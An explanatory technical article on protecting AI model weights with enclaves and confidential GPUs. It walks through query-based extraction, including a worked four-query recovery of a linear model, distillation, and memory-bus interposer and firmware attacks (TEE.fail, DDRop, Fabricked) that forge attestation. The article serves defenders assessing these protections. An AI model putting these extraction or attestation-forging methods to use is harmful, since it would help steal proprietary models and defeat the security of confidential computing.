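# Protecting neural network weights with hardware when attackers can still query the model

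## What is being protected, and from whom

A neural network turns an input into an output layer by layer, multiplying numbers, adding them up and passing the sums through simple fixed functions. Its weights are the stored numbers used in these calculations. Training sets them, and together with the architecture (the order and layout of the operations) they determine what the network computes. The largest language models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, which can fill terabytes of storage. A company can still guard them more easily than most of what it knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on secured servers, with research know-how, which sits in code, messages and people's memories.

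An attacker can read a model's weights from a machine that stores or runs them, or send inputs to the working model and use its outputs to calculate the weights or train an imitation. Hardware designers have mostly tried to prevent the first attack, building processors and GPUs that seal off part of their memory, accelerators that compute correctly only with a secret key, and chips containing programmable logic with a secret configuration. But a protected model still has to answer its users, and anyone who can send it chosen inputs and read the outputs has query access. Hardware papers call such a working copy an oracle.

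### What a thief gains from the file

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the cost of making a model with the cost of using a stolen one. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief needs the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, but doesn't have to pay for data, training runs or failed experiments.

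A paying customer also gets cheap answers, but the provider can limit the number of queries, log them, screen them with separate filtering software and close the account. None of these controls applies to a stolen copy of the weights. The thief can also train the model further on any data they like, for purposes the provider would refuse to serve, and can use the same method to weaken refusals that the provider trained into the weights. The provider cannot recall the copy. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

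An attacker who has the weights can also use them for what *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls reconnaissance. The attacker can work out at leisure which inputs will fool the model, or test whether a particular record was in its training data, and then use the results against the original service.

### Four attackers

The weakest attacker considered here is the API user, who can only query the model over the network. An API user sees the model's answers and sometimes the probability of each possible answer, or the logits, which are the raw scores the model turns into probabilities. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes model extraction attackers who use each round of answers to choose more informative queries for the next, which reduces the total number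 of queries.

The host operator controls the operating system, the firmware or the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer). The operator may be a cloud company, one of its employees, a hacker who has taken over the machine, or a customer who runs the model on their own premises. On an ordinary machine, the operator can read the weights from memory. Encrypting the file on disk does not prevent this, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes them as not yet mature enough for AI models at scale.

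A physical attacker can touch the machine and attach instruments to it. They may chill memory chips to preserve their contents after the power goes off, probe the wires between processor and memory, or record how much current the chip draws. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from electrical emanations outside the room, with equipment that cost $3,000. Many experts think nobody could leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are huge and such channels carry little data. At a thousand bits per second, leaking a terabyte would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Anyone with the key can decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted weights.

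The chip's manufacturer or tester works on the hardware before the model's owner receives it. The manufacturer sees the circuit design, and the tester may set and read the chip's internal registers through its scan chain, the circuitry built in for testing. Neither normally sees weights that the owner loads afterwards. But if the design relies on a secret inside the chip, they are best placed to look for it, and they can often buy a finished chip and query that too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a related threat, in which someone replaces or tampers with hardware on its way to the data centre to create a flaw they can exploit later.

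One person can fill several of these roles. A customer who runs the model on a machine in their own office is both host operator and physical attacker, and has query access by design.

### Enclaves and attestation

The main defence against the host operator is the trusted execution environment, or enclave, a region of a processor whose memory and code the rest of the machine should not be able to read or change. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed statement of which program it is running, called an attestation.

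Attestation lets an owner send weights to a machine that somebody else controls. The owner encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a key service, which releases keys under fixed rules. When the enclave starts, it generates a new key pair and puts the public key in a document with fingerprints of the software it has loaded. The hardware signs the document. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the program the owner approved. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can recover it. The weights are then readable inside the enclave and nowhere else on that machine.

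A side channel leaks secret data despite these protections. The program's output is correct and an observer can't read its memory, but the time it takes, the memory addresses it accesses, the power it draws or the radio waves it gives off depend on the secret data. An observer who measures these can sometimes work out what the data is.

### Copying weights, function or abilities

Papers use "model stealing" to describe quite different results. Here, exact extraction means recovering the weights, up to changes that no query could detect. Such changes always exist in networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, doubling the weights and the constant feeding one neuron while halving the weights leading out of it leaves every output unchanged, as does swapping two neurons within a layer. Jagielski and colleagues reserve the term "exact extraction"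 for a number-for-number copy, which they call impossible to obtain from inputs and outputs because of these undetectable changes. A copy that differs only by such rescaling and reordering is as good as the original for any practical purpose, and they recovered a two-layer network to that standard from queries alone.

An attacker may instead rebuild an equivalent function. If the original computes f, the goal is any model g with g(x) = f(x) for every input x, even if g works differently inside. Suppose a sealed model doubles its input and then triples the result. An attacker who knows that the model only multiplies sends it a 1, gets back a 6 and writes a program that multiplies by 6. The copy is always correct, but the attacker has not learned the 2 and the 3. No number of queries would reveal them, because multiplying by 1 and then by 6 gives the same outputs. Jagielski and colleagues use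 the term "functionally equivalent extraction" for both this result and the recovery of weights. For chips it helps to separate the two, because someone may reproduce what a circuit does without finding the secret key inside it.

Distillation requires much less because the attacker doesn't have to solve for the weights. The attacker collects inputs, has the target model label them, and trains a new model on the pairs. The new model acquires similar abilities with different weights. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used images from a public collection of 1.3 million to imitate a classifier trained on a billion proprietary images. The 2026 campaigns against commercial language models also used distillation.

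Researchers grade such an imitation on accuracy, which is how often it gets the right answer, and fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Training alone seems to achieve only limited fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4 percent of the time, because chance affects the training of both models. So a distilled model may cause the owner serious commercial loss without being a copy of the weights.

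### The perfect-enclave argument

Suppose an enclave works exactly as intended. The weights are readable only inside it, attestation ensures that the key goes only to the program the owner approved, and there is no side channel. The host operator then has an encrypted file they cannot open and can watch only encrypted traffic pass in and out. They can learn about the weights only by sending inputs and reading the answers, as any API user can. The enclave therefore cannot protect whatever those answers reveal about the weights.

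An API user and a host operator can get the same kind of information by querying the model, but the amount can differ. A cloud provider can cut off an API user after ten thousand queries. A host operator with the sealed model on their own machine may be able to query it continuously, unless the program inside the enclave counts queries and the operator cannot reset the counter.

According to RAND, each answer a model gives carries information about the weights that helped produce it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about whether an attacker could use this to extract a large model, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". For some networks, extraction is infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks that return zero almost everywhere, so an attacker must search for the few inputs that produce anything else. With 8-bit inputs, the number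 of queries grows as 256 to the power k for a network of width 3k, reaching about 10²⁴ at k = 10. These networks are worst cases built for the proof, so they are little guide to the networks that people train and sell. They do show that the perfect-enclave argument, which sets a limit on what the hardware can do, does not determine how much any particular model leaks.

Each assumption behind hardware protection can fail, and then the host operator or a physical attacker learns more than an API user. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list cache and other side-channel attacks among the risks that come with the hardware. Batina and colleagues, whose work Jagielski and colleagues cite, recovered a neural network from the power consumption of the microprocessor running it. Attestation fails if someone steals the signing key or if the key service doesn't check signatures properly. A malicious program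 can then pass for the approved one and receive the weights from the service.

Owners break the premise that all the weights are inside the enclave through ordinary decisions. They keep a poorly guarded backup, or they run part of the model on an unprotected GPU because the enclave is slow. Some let an administrator's account edit the rules of the key service, so a hacker who takes over that account can grant themselves permission to decrypt the weights.

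### Four queries to a sealed model

A linear model shows the argument at its plainest. It takes three inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Suppose a model's secret values are w₁ = 0.7, w₂ = −1.2, w₃ = 2.5 and b = 0.4, and the model runs in a perfect enclave. The attacker knows that the model is linear and sends it four inputs.

| Input | Answer | What the attacker works out |
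|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | b = 0.4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.1 | w₁ = 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.8 | w₂ = −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2.9 | w₃ = 2.9 − 0.4 = 2.5 |

These four numbers are the entire model, so the attacker can now predict the answer to an input they never sent. For (2, 1, −1), it is 1.4 − 1.2 − 2.5 + 0.4 = −1.9. The attack took four queries because the model has four unknowns. A linear model with a thousand inputs would take 1,001. The memory encryption held throughout, and the attestation was genuine. An API user and the host operator would each have needed the same four queries.

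Rounding the answers does not by itself protect the weights, because an attacker can send larger inputs. Suppose w₁ is 0.7312 and the service rounds to one decimal place. The input (1, 0, 0) still produces 1.1, which gives the attacker a rough estimate of 0.7. But (1000, 0, 0) produces 731.6, and subtracting 0.4 and dividing by 1000 gives 0.7312. The owner could weaken the attack by refusing inputs that large, but that protection would come from restricting queries, not from the enclave.

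*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) credits the attack on fully linear models to work that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016. Jagielski and colleagues also list an attack by Lowd and Meek that needs only labels, not scores. Neural networks are harder to attack this way because functions like ReLU make them nonlinear, and the subtraction relies on linearity.

### Queries outside the threat model

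Careful designers of enclave systems say openly that they do not defend against attacks through queries. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system for private use of language models with two goals: users should not learn the weights, and the provider should not learn the users' prompts. The paper calls the first goal "readily achieved" because the model runs on a remote server, but this is true only because it puts model stealing through prompts out of scope. The enclave protects the prompts rather than the weights, which the provider can access in full, including on its GPU.

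*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) does aim to hide weights, from the owner of a device that runs somebody else's model partly in an enclave and partly on an ordinary GPU. The model should remain a black box that a client can query, but the client "will learn nothing about the parameters' plaintexts". No enclave can promise this if it is taken literally, since the client of the linear model above learns all four parameters. Shen and colleagues say a few pages later that they do not hide what query results reveal, and they also exclude side channels based on timing and cache access.

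Shen and colleagues measured part of the leakage that remains when attackers can query a protected model. They attacked several protected systems by distillation, training substitute models on the systems' answers to synthetic inputs. One system held the whole model in an enclave, and the substitute trained against it was the least accurate. They count their own design a success because its substitutes did about as badly. Their standard for good protection is thus the leakage from a fully enclosed model, which is sensible for an enclave but still allows some leakage. The only general defences they name against query attacks are checking who is sending queries and limiting how often they can do so.

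Pattern Labs and Anthropic are less explicit. They require defences against attempts to extract the weights from the deployed model, which, read plainly, would include extraction by queries. Their list of risks, which they describe as incomplete, includes forged attestation, leaky hardware, compromised build tools and badly configured key services, but not a customer who sends a large number of queries.

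## Serving a language model from confidential GPUs

Suppose a company has trained a language model with 30 billion weights and wants to run it on a rented server with an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 60 GB and fits on one card. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties: the model owner, the service provider who runs the machine, and the user who sends prompts. Each assumes the other two might steal from it. The owner wants to keep the weights from the provider and the user, the user wants to keep prompts and answers from both companies, and the provider wants to show that it can see neither the weights nor the user's prompts and answers. A system can protect the weights without protecting the prompts, or the reverse, and the steps below describe how the weights are protected.

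### From storage to the first answer

The owner encrypts the weights on its own servers and uploads the encrypted file to the provider's storage. Commonly, a data key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a key service, which decrypts the data key for anyone whose request meets its rules. Without the encryption, anyone with access to the storage, including the provider's staff or a hacker with the owner's stolen cloud password, could copy the model. They can't immediately use an encrypted copy, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a patient thief could keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

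The provider then starts a confidential virtual machine on a server whose CPU supports Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The CPU creates a temporary key for this virtual machine and uses it to encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to its private part of main memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor or an attacker who chilled and removed the memory chips could read the decrypted weights there. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) that the GPU's confidential mode requires such a virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes few details of its design, so they pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

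The software that starts inside the virtual machine is a general program that loads and runs whichever model it receives. It is not secret, and the owner can't hide a key in it because anyone who took it apart would find the key. The owner needs to know that the program never copies weights out. Reading the source code isn't enough, since whoever compiles the program could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party compile the same source independently and check that the results are identical.

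The next step is attestation, in which the CPU signs a statement about the virtual machine and the GPU must sign one of its own. Otherwise the provider could attach a card with altered firmware and collect the weights as they arrived. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware. It also combines a secret built into the chip with fingerprints of that firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign its statement.

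A program in the virtual machine verifies this report against a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's own. It uses a local copy of the last certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one, and queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the report's 64 measurements of firmware and settings with NVIDIA's published reference values to check that the GPU is in the expected state. The owner no longer has to trust the provider's administrators, but does have to trust NVIDIA, which issues the identities and the reference values and runs the revocation service.

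The virtual machine can now request the data key from the service that holds the keys, which NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls a key broker. The broker checks the CPU and GPU evidence, confirms that the software is the version the owner approved, and sends the data key encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it. If the provider starts an altered version of the loading program, its fingerprint will be different and the broker won't send the key. This check relies on the attestation being genuine, and attackers have forged attestations, as the next section describes.

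Someone still has to run the broker, and that party may be able to overrule it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations:

- The provider's own key service is the most convenient, since it may already support rules based on attestation. But the provider has physical and network access to it and could bypass the rules.
- A broker on the owner's machine removes that risk. The owner's engineers then have to protect the keys and check attestation documents correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect both to be difficult.
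- A broker inside the enclave can generate the key there and never let it out. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this arrangement, although some enclaves have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

For a dangerous model, the owner can also keep the broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights. If the owner finds a flaw in the loading program and releases a new version, the broker must stop accepting the old one. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, which still passes attestation, and exploit the flaw once the key arrives.

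The virtual machine uses the data key to decrypt the weights in its private memory, then must send them to the GPU over PCIe, the link that connects a processor to its expansion cards. If the link is unencrypted, an attacker with a recording device on it could copy every weight. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed neural networks from PCIe traffic with no loss of accuracy.

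In confidential mode, the driver and the GPU first establish a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts data with one of these keys and leaves it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can read. A copying unit on the GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. The unit changes a counter with each transfer so that it can detect old data replayed by an attacker.

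Once the GPU is ready for prompts, the provider may decrypt them and pass them on, or the user may encrypt them so that only the enclave can read them. Either way, the GPU's cores read the weights from its memory in plaintext as they compute the answer. On an ordinary H100, the host's administrator could read that memory and the GPU's control registers over the PCIe link. Confidential mode blocks this access to protected memory and to most of the registers. It also disables debugging tools and performance counters that might expose the computation.

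When the deployment ends, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host regains access to it. Without this step, the next customer to rent the card might find the weights still in memory.

### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues tested how well the H100 blocks access to its register window in confidential mode. They read all 16 MB of the window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, only 1,042 reads did, or 0.02 percent. NVIDIA does not document what those 1,042 fields contain, so an outsider can't tell whether they matter.

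They also examined six routes that data and commands take between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route to the GPU's control processor, the driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the headers readable. The host can follow the progress of commands and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the markers that show which command comes next. On another route, transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than small ones, so someone timing them could estimate their size. The signal that the GPU sends when it has finished wiping a block of memory is unprotected, because the unit responsible can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it.

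None of these findings exposed weights. They might help an observer infer what kind of computation is running, but Gu and colleagues did not reconstruct any part of a model from them. More importantly, they could not fully check the route the weights take, because it runs through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. They saw CUDA fetch the encryption keys for the copying units and inferred the rest of the route from what a secure design would require. In their summary of six routes, they mark this one's confidentiality as unknown.

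The design protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so the host can always shut the service down. The threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the internal wiring or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk may deter a thief with access to one card, but it may not deter a state that can buy many cards to practise on.

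A break-in to the virtual machine would do more damage than any of these leaks, because the virtual machine decrypts the weights before the GPU receives them and fully controls the GPU's configuration. The weights are therefore no safer than the Intel or AMD processor running the virtual machine, however well NVIDIA protects the GPU.

### H100 and Blackwell

The largest models need several GPUs, and the data that passes between them also needs protection. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them under one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. But the mode encrypts only the links to the CPU. NVIDIA left the direct links between GPUs, called NVLink, unencrypted to improve performance.

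Someone who taps NVLink while the model answers a query sees mostly intermediate results, since each GPU already has its share of the weights. These results can still reveal weights, because a linear layer does the same kind of arithmetic as the four-query example in the previous section. An attacker who sees enough pairs of inputs and outputs can solve for the layer's weights.

Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software to use them came later. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, users ask when the feature will work on the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, and one eventually confirms that eight B200s run together with driver version 590. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the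 protected area to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's protection ends at the edge of this area. If a model is spread over several racks, its owner has to encrypt the traffic between them separately.

| | H100 | B200 and B300 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | First supported with one GPU per virtual machine |
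| GPU memory | Plaintext behind access controls | Sources conflict | Encrypted |

### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

Sources agree that the H100 keeps weights in HBM as plaintext and relies on access controls to keep others out, but they disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. In their 2025 performance study, *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues write that Blackwell's B100 adds HBM encryption, but they did not test one because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode at the time. Jain and colleagues (June 2026) write that confidential computing on both generations controls access to HBM without encrypting it, citing Gu and colleagues, who experimented only on the H100.

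Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI hosting, also describes HBM as unencrypted. Its description covers Blackwell, since it lists NVLink encryption among the protections. Tinfoil explains that HBM is left unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the GPU. Confidential computing assumes that an attacker can read anything that leaves the chip, so data on outside wiring needs encryption.

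NVIDIA states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic to its external memory chips. This fits Tinfoil's explanation, because those chips are outside the package. Other Blackwell cards may not encrypt their memory, and the release notes don't settle the question for the B200 and B300, the data-centre GPUs most likely to run a large model.

Plaintext HBM seems more likely for these two. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to add noticeable overhead on Blackwell, because it caused a large part of the overhead they measured on CPUs. Yet NVIDIA's figures for the B300, given below, are no worse than those for the H100. This is weak evidence, since dedicated circuits could encrypt memory with almost no overhead. An owner who worries about attacks on the package should plan as if the weights were readable in HBM.

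*CloakLM* is a software defence for weights that sit unencrypted in memory. AI software normally stores a model in long, unbroken stretches of GPU memory, in the order of its layers, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in 2 MB blocks. It also fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which raised the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

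Jain and colleagues tested the scattering against an attacker who had a full copy of the memory, knew the architecture and had one correct input-output pair. The attacker tried different orders of the pieces, looking for one that made the model give the right output. With normal storage, this attack recovered models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it could not recover a 64 MB model in the same time. Such a model fills 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways.

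But the copied memory still contains every weight in plaintext, and this attacker did not use the weights' values. A cleverer attacker could look for statistical patterns that link neighbouring blocks or, if the owner had adapted a public model, match each block with the most similar part of the original. Jain and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

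CloakLM's security also depends on a trusted host operating system and hypervisor, so by itself it does not protect against the host operator. It is meant to stop attackers elsewhere in the data centre, such as another customer or someone with a device on the link. Jain and colleagues present it as an addition to confidential computing, but they tested it on L40S cards, which do not have a confidential mode.

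### What the protection costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured the H100's confidential mode on rented Azure servers running the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an openly available language model. The mode reduced the number of tokens generated per second by between 4.4 and 7.5 percent. The loss was smaller when the GPU handled longer inputs or more requests at once. Most of the extra work comes from encrypting transfers and securely starting each piece of computation, which take a smaller share of the GPU's time when it has more to compute. Reading the weights takes no extra time, since they are already in plaintext in GPU memory.

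In July 2026, NVIDIA claimed that Blackwell in confidential mode achieves "up to 98%" of its unprotected performance. NVIDIA measured this itself, on B300 GPUs running a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. The 14 throughput results in its published table show losses from 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with an average of about 3.9 percent. Only two reach 98 percent of unprotected throughput. The table doesn't show how long a user waits for the first token. NVIDIA also used software tuned for confidential mode, so older installations may lose more performance.

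The two sets of results are similar even though the GPUs, models and software were different. It seems safe to expect a loss of several percent on a busy server. Jain and colleagues give a higher figure for delay, 10 to 20 percent, and cite Chrapek and colleagues among their sources, but the 20 percent in the Chrapek study is an upper bound for models running on CPUs.

Small models can run entirely on a confidential CPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU when it handled few requests, because most of the expensive card sat idle. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Confidential CPUs also encrypt their main memory, so an owner who can accept slow answers avoids the uncertainty about HBM. Computing directly on encrypted weights would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Chrapek and colleagues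 estimated that it takes up to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary computation.

A model too large for one confidential machine has to be split across several, which could slow it far more than the few percent lost on each GPU. In a study that Chrapek and colleagues cite, servers with confidential H100s exchanged data at 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary servers, because all the data had to pass through the CPU.

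### Weights on a customer's machine

Some customers want the model on hardware they control, for example to keep data inside their own country. They then fill the roles of both host operator and physical attacker, and a contract may be the only thing that stops them from copying the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a standard for this situation. The company's Imran Siddique said that "WCM protects the model from the customer" in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

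The model's builder signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights. When the customer starts the model, the machine requests a challenge, which is a single-use random value, from a key broker. The CPU ties its signed evidence to this challenge, as does the GPU if the builder requires it, so that nobody can present old evidence.

The rest works like the key release described above, with the conditions written in a standard form that different companies can use. The builder can also withdraw permission later. Refusing further key requests would stop the model from starting again, but a machine already running has the key in memory, so the builder would need another way to stop it.

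OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard, and all of them pass. They show that the code follows the rules when it receives artificial evidence signed with artificial certificates, but they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's program in a single ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, so the person running it can see everything in it. OPAQUE says it completed the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two clouds. A builder would have to repeat the exchange on the customer's own hardware to learn whether that machine is secure.

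Even if a test on real hardware succeeded, the broker still couldn't distinguish genuine signatures from those made with a signing key extracted from a chip. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to published physical attacks. The risk is greater here than in a cloud because the customer can work on the machine in private for as long as they like.

### What an API user gets

The API user gets the same answers as before, including logits if the service returned them, because the GPU receives exactly the weights that the owner encrypted and computes the same function as an unprotected GPU. An attacker could still recover the four numbers in the previous section's linear model from a confidential H100 with the same four queries. The attack becomes slightly slower at most. If the GPU's speed is the limit, an attacker who could once collect a million answers in a day might now collect 920,000 to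 960,000.

A bug in the serving program might also let a user reach the weights. Attestation verifies which program is running but doesn't check it for bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in the code that reads prompts could let an attacker run their own code inside the enclave, where the weights are readable. NVIDIA likewise lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its design does not cover.

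Protecting users' prompts can make extraction harder to notice. In the strictest designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, users can verify that the enclave does not save or log what they send. An owner who checks query logs for extraction attempts would have to stop doing so or screen queries inside the enclave. But users can inspect the enclave's code, so an attacker who signs up as a customer could read the screening rules before sending any queries.

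## Attacks on enclave memory and attestation: TEE.fail and Fabricked

The key release described in the previous section is safe only if the broker can trust the server's signed statement. Since October 2025, researchers have produced false statements that pass the broker's check in two ways. TEE.fail recovered an Intel signing key by monitoring the wires between processor and memory. Fabricked got an AMD processor to sign a false statement itself, without extracting AMD's key. Neither attack queries the model, so query limits don't stop them. Both require control of a server, so an API user can't carry them out.

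### Why encrypted memory repeats itself

The cipher that protects a confidential server's main memory mixes in the data's address, so the same value produces different ciphertext at two addresses. The encryption is deterministic, meaning that identical data at the same address produces identical ciphertext as long as the key stays the same (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

Suppose a program writes a secret value, either 0 or 1, to the same address five times. Someone watching the wires sees only the ciphertext, shortened here to two characters.

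| Write | Secret value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9F | 9F |
| 2 | 1 | 3C | 71 |
| 3 | 1 | 3C | E4 |
| 4 | 0 | 9F | 0B |
| 5 | 1 | 3C | A8 |

With deterministic encryption, the observer can see that writes 1 and 4 match, and that writes 2, 3 and 5 match. If they also know that the program always starts by writing 0, they can work out that 9F means 0 and 3C means 1, and read the whole sequence without the key. They need a separate dictionary for each address, because 0 might encrypt to 5D at another address. When the encryption changes with every write, knowing the first value doesn't help with the others.

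The method suits data with few possible values. The cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes, which can take about 10³⁸ values, so nobody can compile a dictionary for a random key that passes by whole. An attacker has to find a moment when the program handles the key in small pieces. (Ciphertext patterns can also reveal weights directly, which a later section covers.)

Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs varied the encryption on every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server version gave up such protections to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The 30-billion-weight model in the previous section needs more than a hundred times the old limit, so returning to the old design would not help its owner.

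### Reading Intel's signing key

The TEE.fail team came from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). They placed an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, in servers with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, and they say a hobbyist could build it.

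The attacker also needs control of the operating system, because the equipment captures only part of the memory traffic and the attacker has to make the target data appear in that part. The physical attacker must therefore also operate the host or work with someone who does.

Chuang and colleagues targeted a small Intel enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys. Both of Intel's enclave technologies depend on it, TDX for whole virtual machines and SGX for single programs. Each signature uses a fresh random number that must stay secret, because anyone who learns it can calculate the signing key from the signature. The code processes this number a few bits at a time, and for each piece it fetches an entry from a table whose contents are public. An observer who has recorded the table in encrypted form can match each fetched entry to its place in the table, as 3C matched 1 above, and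 so recover the bits from a single signing operation.

With the stolen key, the team certified attestation keys they had made themselves, which let them sign any report on any processor. The key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", so a verifier checking for missing security updates would have found none. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on digital credentials that itself relies on enclaves, concludes that extracting such a key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

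On AMD's Zen 5 servers, TEE.fail extracted signing keys that the OpenSSL cryptography library was using inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not stop an attacker who reads the ciphertext from the memory bus.

### Borrowing another computer's GPU

TEE.fail did not compromise the keys that NVIDIA's GPUs use to sign their reports. But the owner relies on the CPU's attestation alone to know that the approved program is checking those reports. An attacker who can forge this attestation can pass along a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. The report shows that a sound GPU exists somewhere, but the weights may go elsewhere.

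Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software under TDX. By presenting a different computer's GPU attestation as their own, they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications with no enclave protection. One of the applications was a front end for a language model.

### Interposers on older and newer servers

TEE.fail had two predecessors in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM. According to Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), both predecessors targeted SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use the older DDR4 memory. WireTap came from the same group as TEE.fail and also used a dictionary of ciphertexts compiled by passive observation.

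Battering RAM interferes with memory through an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a cheap DDR4 interposer of this kind evades the startup search for duplicate addresses. Intel's *More information encrypted memory frameworks* recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeons as extra protection against Battering RAM. That mode detects changes to memory, so it should not affect TEE.fail, which only reads memory.

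DDRop, a newer attack, appeared in September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes an interposer costing under $200 that silently drops memory writes. If a program changes a permission from "allowed" to "forbidden" and the write never arrives, the processor later reads the old encrypted value and treats it as current. The researchers took full control of virtual machines protected by TDX and forged attestation, though the effect on AMD's system was more limited. Besides removing repeated ciphertexts, Intel and AMD would therefore need to make their processors check that each value they read is the latest one written.

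### Fabricked

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needs no interposer. The attacker controls only software on the host, namely the hypervisor and the boot firmware, which sets up the machine before the operating system starts. AMD states that the security of SEV-SNP does not rely on this firmware, so by AMD's own account SEV-SNP should withstand the attack.

An AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in this network determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The boot firmware fills in the rules for devices and should then send a command to lock them to AMD's security processor, a separate unit that runs only AMD's code. The security processor did not check that this command had been sent, so firmware that skipped it left the device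 rules open to change while the machine was running.

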